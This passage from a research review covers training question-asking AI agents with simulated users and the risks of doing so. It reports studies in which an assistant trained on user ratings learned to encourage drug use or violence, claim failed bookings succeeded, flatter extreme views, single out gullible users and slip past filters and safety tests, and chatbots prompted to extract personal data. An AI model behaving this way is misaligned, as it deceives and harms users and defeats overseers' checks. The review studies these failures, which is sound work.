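Phan and colleagues report that the 9-billion-parameter version beats current frontier models on four tests of realism, including the index from the 451-person study. This suggests that fine-tuning doesn't in itself cause low scores on that index. Part of the model's lead on SOUL, another of the four tests, comes from having trained on SOUL tasks.

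Phan and colleagues also report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeds 63.6% of the time with real people and 82–84% of the time with frontier simulators. Its success rate with trained simulators is much closer to the human figure. But Zhou and colleagues also measured 63.6%, using GPT-5.2 as the agent. If Phan and colleagues took the figure from that study, some of the gap comes from using a newer agent.

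They then trained agents in settings such as those of UserRL, with either GPT-5.5 or MIMESIS as the user, and tested them with nine simulators not used in training. The agents trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine, scoring 29.54 on average, compared with 26.10 for those trained with GPT-5.5. The difference was smallest with Claude Opus 5 as the user (1.46 points) and largest with Gemini 3.8 Flash (4.55).

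One of the nine was Ditto, which Sun, Zhou and colleagues trained with both scores and written criticism of its replies (*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, 2026). With Ditto as the user, the average rose from 27.59 to 29.76. Ditto and MIMESIS both build on Qwen models, but there were also gains with Claude and Gemini as users, so the benefit isn't limited to that family.

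The private thoughts have a second use. After a practice conversation, a coach model reads the simulator's thought and its next message, then writes a note on how the agent could have done better. The method compares the probability of each token in the agent's reply with and without the note, and training gives more weight to tokens that the note makes more likely:

$$g = \sigma(\beta \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log p(\text{token} \mid \text{conversation, note}) - \log p(\text{token} \mid \text{conversation})$$

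Suppose the agent's reply begins with a question and, according to the note, the user hadn't mentioned a budget. If the note raises the probability of the word "budget" from 0.1 to 0.4, Δ is log 4, and with β at 1 the weight is 0.8. A word whose probability falls from 0.4 to 0.1 gets a weight of 0.2. This coaching raised the average score further, to 31.09. However, the simulator invents the thoughts, so the quality of the coaching depends on how accurately they reflect what users think.

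Phan and colleagues' comparison of trained agents didn't include human users. It also doesn't show which part of MIMESIS helps, because the only other simulator used for training was GPT-5.5. A simulator that was only fine-tuned on conversations, like UserLM, might have worked as well.

Mixing several simulators is another possible fix. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks, finds a large gap in behaviour, and proposes combining pairs of simulators whose behaviours complement each other. Narrowing that gap would not by itself show that an assistant learns more from the pair.

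### Making users less forthcoming

If simulated users are too helpful, the simplest remedy is to remove some of what they say. Bao and colleagues replaced each sentence of a simulated customer's replies with the word "inaudible" with a probability of 20% or 40%. The simulator didn't know what had gone missing, so its goals and knowledge stayed the same. The researchers trained agents with GRPO on two sets of tasks, online shopping (τ²-bench) and travel and restaurant bookings (ToolWOZ). These are the success rates for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model:

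| User in training | Shopping, full replies | Shopping, 40% removed | Bookings, full replies | Bookings, 40% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Full replies | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 20% removed | 45.1% | 40.2% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| 40% removed | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Every agent did worse when sentences were missing from users' replies, and practising with incomplete replies didn't reliably help. The largest improvement with incomplete replies was about three points, while three runs of one setup differed by up to 6.1 points. In the shopping tasks, agents trained with incomplete replies also did worse with customers who gave complete ones. Mixing complete and incomplete replies, or removing more sentences as training went on, didn't clearly help either.

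A prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made the agent ask five times as often after a reply with missing sentences, but success changed by less than two points. When the researchers went back to places where an important detail had been lost, a single request at the right moment recovered far more than asking after every gap. The agent was poor at finding that moment because it flagged as missing about half the details it had already received.

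Their own method, STAGPO, makes the agent write down before each action what the task needs, what is still missing and how it is filling the gap. Suppose four attempts at a restaurant booking reach a point where the day is missing. Two ask for the day and succeed, and two repeat a failed search and fail. GRPO gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, even turns that made no difference. STAGPO also compares the four turns at that point, so the two questions earn extra credit.

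After STAGPO training with 40% of sentences removed from the simulated user's replies, the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 81.5% of bookings when tested with equally incomplete replies, compared with 74.8% for GRPO. On the shopping tasks, the figures were 42.7% and 39.2%. STAGPO starts from a model fine-tuned on 33 example dialogues, while these GRPO agents started without that fine-tuning. But another method with the same start as STAGPO reached only 59.1% on bookings, so the examples alone don't explain the gain. Given the variation between runs, the improvement on bookings is probably real, but the one on shopping may not be.

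All the users in these tests were simulated. Randomly deleting sentences also doesn't reproduce what people leave out. Someone ordering a meal will usually give the day but forget to mention an allergy, and may notice from the agent's reply that something has gone wrong. Bao and colleagues' results suggest that making a simulator harder to deal with isn't enough to make it a better training partner, at least with ordinary reinforcement learning. The learned simulator in Suh and colleagues' study was also harder for every assistant, but its difficulties came from real conversations.

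## Questions that steer or exploit the person answering

Even if a simulator replied exactly as people do, training could still leave out how questions affect the person answering. A simulated user's persona or goal normally stays the same throughout the conversation, and questions can't harm it. If the Questioner asks Zara about her health, her debts or her marriage, the Roleplayer answers and nobody is worse off. Unless the researchers add a penalty, training rewards a leading or intrusive question like any other if it raises the score. In MIMESIS, Phan and colleagues taught their simulator to hold information back, but the agent's reward still measures how well it does the task, not whether the conversation harms the user.

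### Training on users' approval

The clearest evidence that models can learn to exploit simulated users comes from general assistants, not models trained to ask questions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Companies have good reason to use such ratings because they are free and track customer satisfaction.

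Another copy of Llama wrote any further messages from the user and supplied the ratings, except in the advice setting, where GPT-4o-mini did the rating. In each round, the researchers trained the assistant on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single replies marked good or bad and doesn't need pairs of replies to compare. A variant of expert iteration, the method behind STaR-GATE, gave similar results in preliminary tests.

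| Setting | What tends to earn a good rating | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: the user is tempted by drugs, theft or violence | Supporting the temptation | To encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Booking: the booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, talk the user out of the trip or change the subject |
| Advice: the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
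| Politics: the user's question reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had safety training and rarely behaved this way in most of the settings. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned it too.

In the booking setting, some of the assistant's evasions are questions. After a failed booking, it might ask whether the user really wants to visit New York in this weather, or ask for more details as if nothing had gone wrong. Someone reading only the messages could mistake either for a sensible clarifying question.

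In these first tests, a harmful reply could get a high rating from any of the simulated users. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would appreciate difficult advice. The researchers therefore made most of the therapy users reward good advice and gave the rest backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could also learn this when the susceptible users' backgrounds didn't describe them as gullible.

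The average reward shows why a small minority is enough:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 0.98\, R_{\text{others}} + 0.02\, R_{\text{susceptible}}$$

If the assistant can tell the two groups apart, it can increase the second term without reducing the first. A smaller group gives it fewer examples to learn from, but the incentive remains. A Questioner may be especially able to tell the groups apart, because its training teaches it to find out whom it is talking to.

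No people took part in the study. Williams and colleagues wrote the users' weaknesses into the simulation, so their results show what training does when some users are susceptible but don't measure how many real users are. They also concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. To support their findings, they cite a separate study in which training on human feedback led models to mislead their human raters about factual and coding answers.

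### Remedies that partly worked

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety examples to the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. But they improved the assistant's scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity, which made it look safer than it was.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a written set of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and they also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and politics settings, the assistant could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that passed the filter.

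In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings, but the assistant learned to talk people out of booking instead. The filter was worse at recognising this subtler behaviour. Leading questions can be just as subtle, so a judge model might miss many of them too.

Standard tests didn't reliably detect the problem either. The trained assistant scored about the same as the original on tests of flattery and toxicity when only 2% of therapy users were susceptible. When the researchers had a trained assistant write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

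Since the study came out in November 2024, other researchers have looked at related risks for general assistants. El and Zou (2025) report in *Moloch's Bargain* that misalignment can emerge when language models compete for audiences. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that harmless training material can also lead to misalignment if a model repeatedly learns from its own output. In one of its experiments, the simulated users offer only praise or harmless preferences, such as for clear explanations, and accept refusals without complaint. If the argument is right, removing susceptible users from training wouldn't be enough to prevent misalignment.

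### How the wording of a question changes the answer

A question can also steer people when nobody means any harm. Methods that learn from human preferences assume some rule by which people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could get people to follow the assumed rule more closely.

Participants learned a game in which a delivery van loses a point per move, gains a point per coin and earns 50 points at its destination. They then compared pairs of short routes. A route that collects coins while heading away from the destination may have the higher score so far, but a route towards the destination can be the better decision. One rule is to choose the route with the higher score so far, and another is to choose the route that gives up less compared with the best possible play.

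The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer?" and changed only this question for the other groups. In a second experiment, they added tunnels that move the van to a random place, and tested a third rule, which is to choose the route with the best expected final score. Each percentage is the share of answers that matched the intended rule.

| Map | Reworded question | Intended rule | Neutral question | Reworded question's result |
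|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Score so far | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Original | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Least given up | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| With tunnels | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Least given up | 65.9% | 61.2% |
| With tunnels | "Which path do you prefer to start with?" | Best expected final score | 67.8% | 69.4% |

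Only the first change, an increase of 10.4 percentage points, was statistically significant. The question about decision-making moved the answers away from its intended rule, slightly on the original map and by 4.7 points on the map with tunnels, but both changes could be due to chance. The last question moved the answers significantly towards the rule about giving up the least, but not towards its intended rule, on a measure of how well each rule predicts the answers.

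Each group had only nine or ten people, who each judged about 50 pairs of routes. A few people with unusual habits could have a large effect on these figures, so the tests probably understate the uncertainty.

A stronger intervention had a larger and more consistent effect. Displaying each route's score so far, without telling people to use it, raised the share of answers matching the rule based on that score from 48.6% to 75.3%. Displaying how much each route gave up raised the share matching the rule based on that amount from 55.9% to 75.8%. Each group had about 40 people.

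The differences are unlikely to reflect different goals, because all the participants had learned the same scoring rules and the researchers excluded those who had misunderstood the game. A person's answer to a Questioner may therefore partly reflect how the Questioner asked. "Would you like something quick?" and "What matters most to you about dinner?" could lead to different recipes for the same person. But the study used fixed questions about routes in a game, not questions from a language model, so it doesn't show how strongly a trained Questioner would influence people.

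Simulated users may also react differently from people to a leading question. People tend to agree with a statement whatever they believe, which is why survey designers avoid questions that ask whether someone agrees. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that several language models instead lean towards answering "no", whether that means agreement or disagreement, across tasks in English, German and Polish. Stating the answer in the simulated user's persona may reduce this bias, but a Questioner can't learn to avoid leading people from simulated users that aren't led in the same way.

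### Getting people to talk about themselves

Most of the training methods in this field reward a Questioner for bringing out information, and people turn out to give a chatbot a good deal of it. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots. They combined three open models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B) with four kinds of prompt:

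- The benign chatbot simply talked to people.
- The direct chatbot asked for personal information at every turn.
- The helpful chatbot dealt with the person's request first and then asked for personal information.
- The reciprocal chatbot did the same but also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

Participants could talk about anything they liked. They learned the study's real purpose only afterwards, when they could withdraw their data. A language model then counted the personal details in each conversation, using 103 categories such as age, income and health. Its counts agreed well with a researcher's in a sample of 60 conversations.

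More than 90% of people who used one of the three kinds of data-seeking chatbot disclosed personal information. When the researchers instead offered a form in exchange for a more personalised chat, 24% did. The direct and helpful chatbots collected the most details, but people also found them riskier and more often gave them false information (33 of the 40 cases the researchers verified).

The reciprocal chatbots collected less information, though still significantly more than the benign ones. People trusted them about as much as the benign chatbots and were about as unlikely to report giving false details. So friendliness is a poor sign that a question is harmless, and rewards that depend heavily on how engaging the assistant seems, like CollabLLM's, call for caution.

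One participant asked a helpful chatbot for advice about changing jobs, expecting questions about their skills, and was annoyed when it asked for their name and age. A Questioner trained like STaR-GATE's could make a similar mistake, because STaR-GATE's gold responses draw on people's hobbies and relationships even when the request is about a job interview.

The chatbots in this study were told to collect personal data, whereas STaR-GATE's Questioner learns to ask people about themselves in order to help them. The results therefore show how much people will disclose when a chatbot asks, not that trained Questioners ask for more information than they need.

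### Whether a fixed goal protects the user

One can reply that most Questioners don't learn from approval. In the picture study by Pranav M R and colleagues, for example, the reward is the share of hidden details the model recovers. The researchers choose those details before the conversation starts, so the model gains nothing by talking the user into wanting a different picture. In the study by Williams and colleagues, by contrast, the user gives the rating after the assistant has had a chance to influence it.

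This is a good reply to the concern about changed preferences. STaR-GATE has the same protection, because the Oracle writes the gold response before seeing any conversation. CollabLLM has less protection because of its engagement rating. But even a completely fixed goal protects people only during training. A real user may not yet know what they want, and a leading question can then shape their preference without anyone noticing.

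A fixed goal does nothing for privacy. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, train a model to work out what type of user it is talking to, and they assume that this type stays the same throughout the conversation. In one of their settings, a simulated user wants exercise advice suited to their age, personality and injuries. Besides the usual reward *R*, the model earns a bonus at each turn for improving its guess:

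$$r_t = R_t + \gamma\,\phi(b_{t+1}) - \phi(b_t)$$

Here *bₜ* is the model's belief about the user at turn *t*, φ measures how good that belief is, and γ slightly discounts later rewards. Wan and colleagues cite a theorem that a bonus of this form doesn't change which behaviour is best overall. In principle, the bonus should therefore speed up learning without making it worthwhile to collect information for its own sake. But neither part of the reward penalises intruding on privacy. A fitness coach needs to know about an injury, but the bonus would also reward asking about something private if the answer improved the model's belief about the user, even if it hardly changed the advice.

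A possible remedy is to extend Berant and colleagues' penalty for each question by making it larger for sensitive ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that asking about a user's budget improves the answer by 10 points and asking about their medical history improves it by 12. Without a privacy penalty, the model should ask about the medical history. With a 5-point penalty for health questions, that question is worth only 7 points, so the model should ask about the budget. A question about food allergies that improved a recipe by 40 points would still be worth asking. The penalty is hard to set because people differ in what they consider private and in whom they trust with it.

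A fixed goal doesn't protect the user's time and patience either, unless the reward also penalises the model for using them up, as Berant and colleagues' reward and CollabLLM's do. In Zhan and colleagues' study, people complained when the largest model asked several questions at once, and one asked for "one at a time maybe?" A penalty for each message could make this worse, because a message with five questions would incur the same penalty as a message with one.
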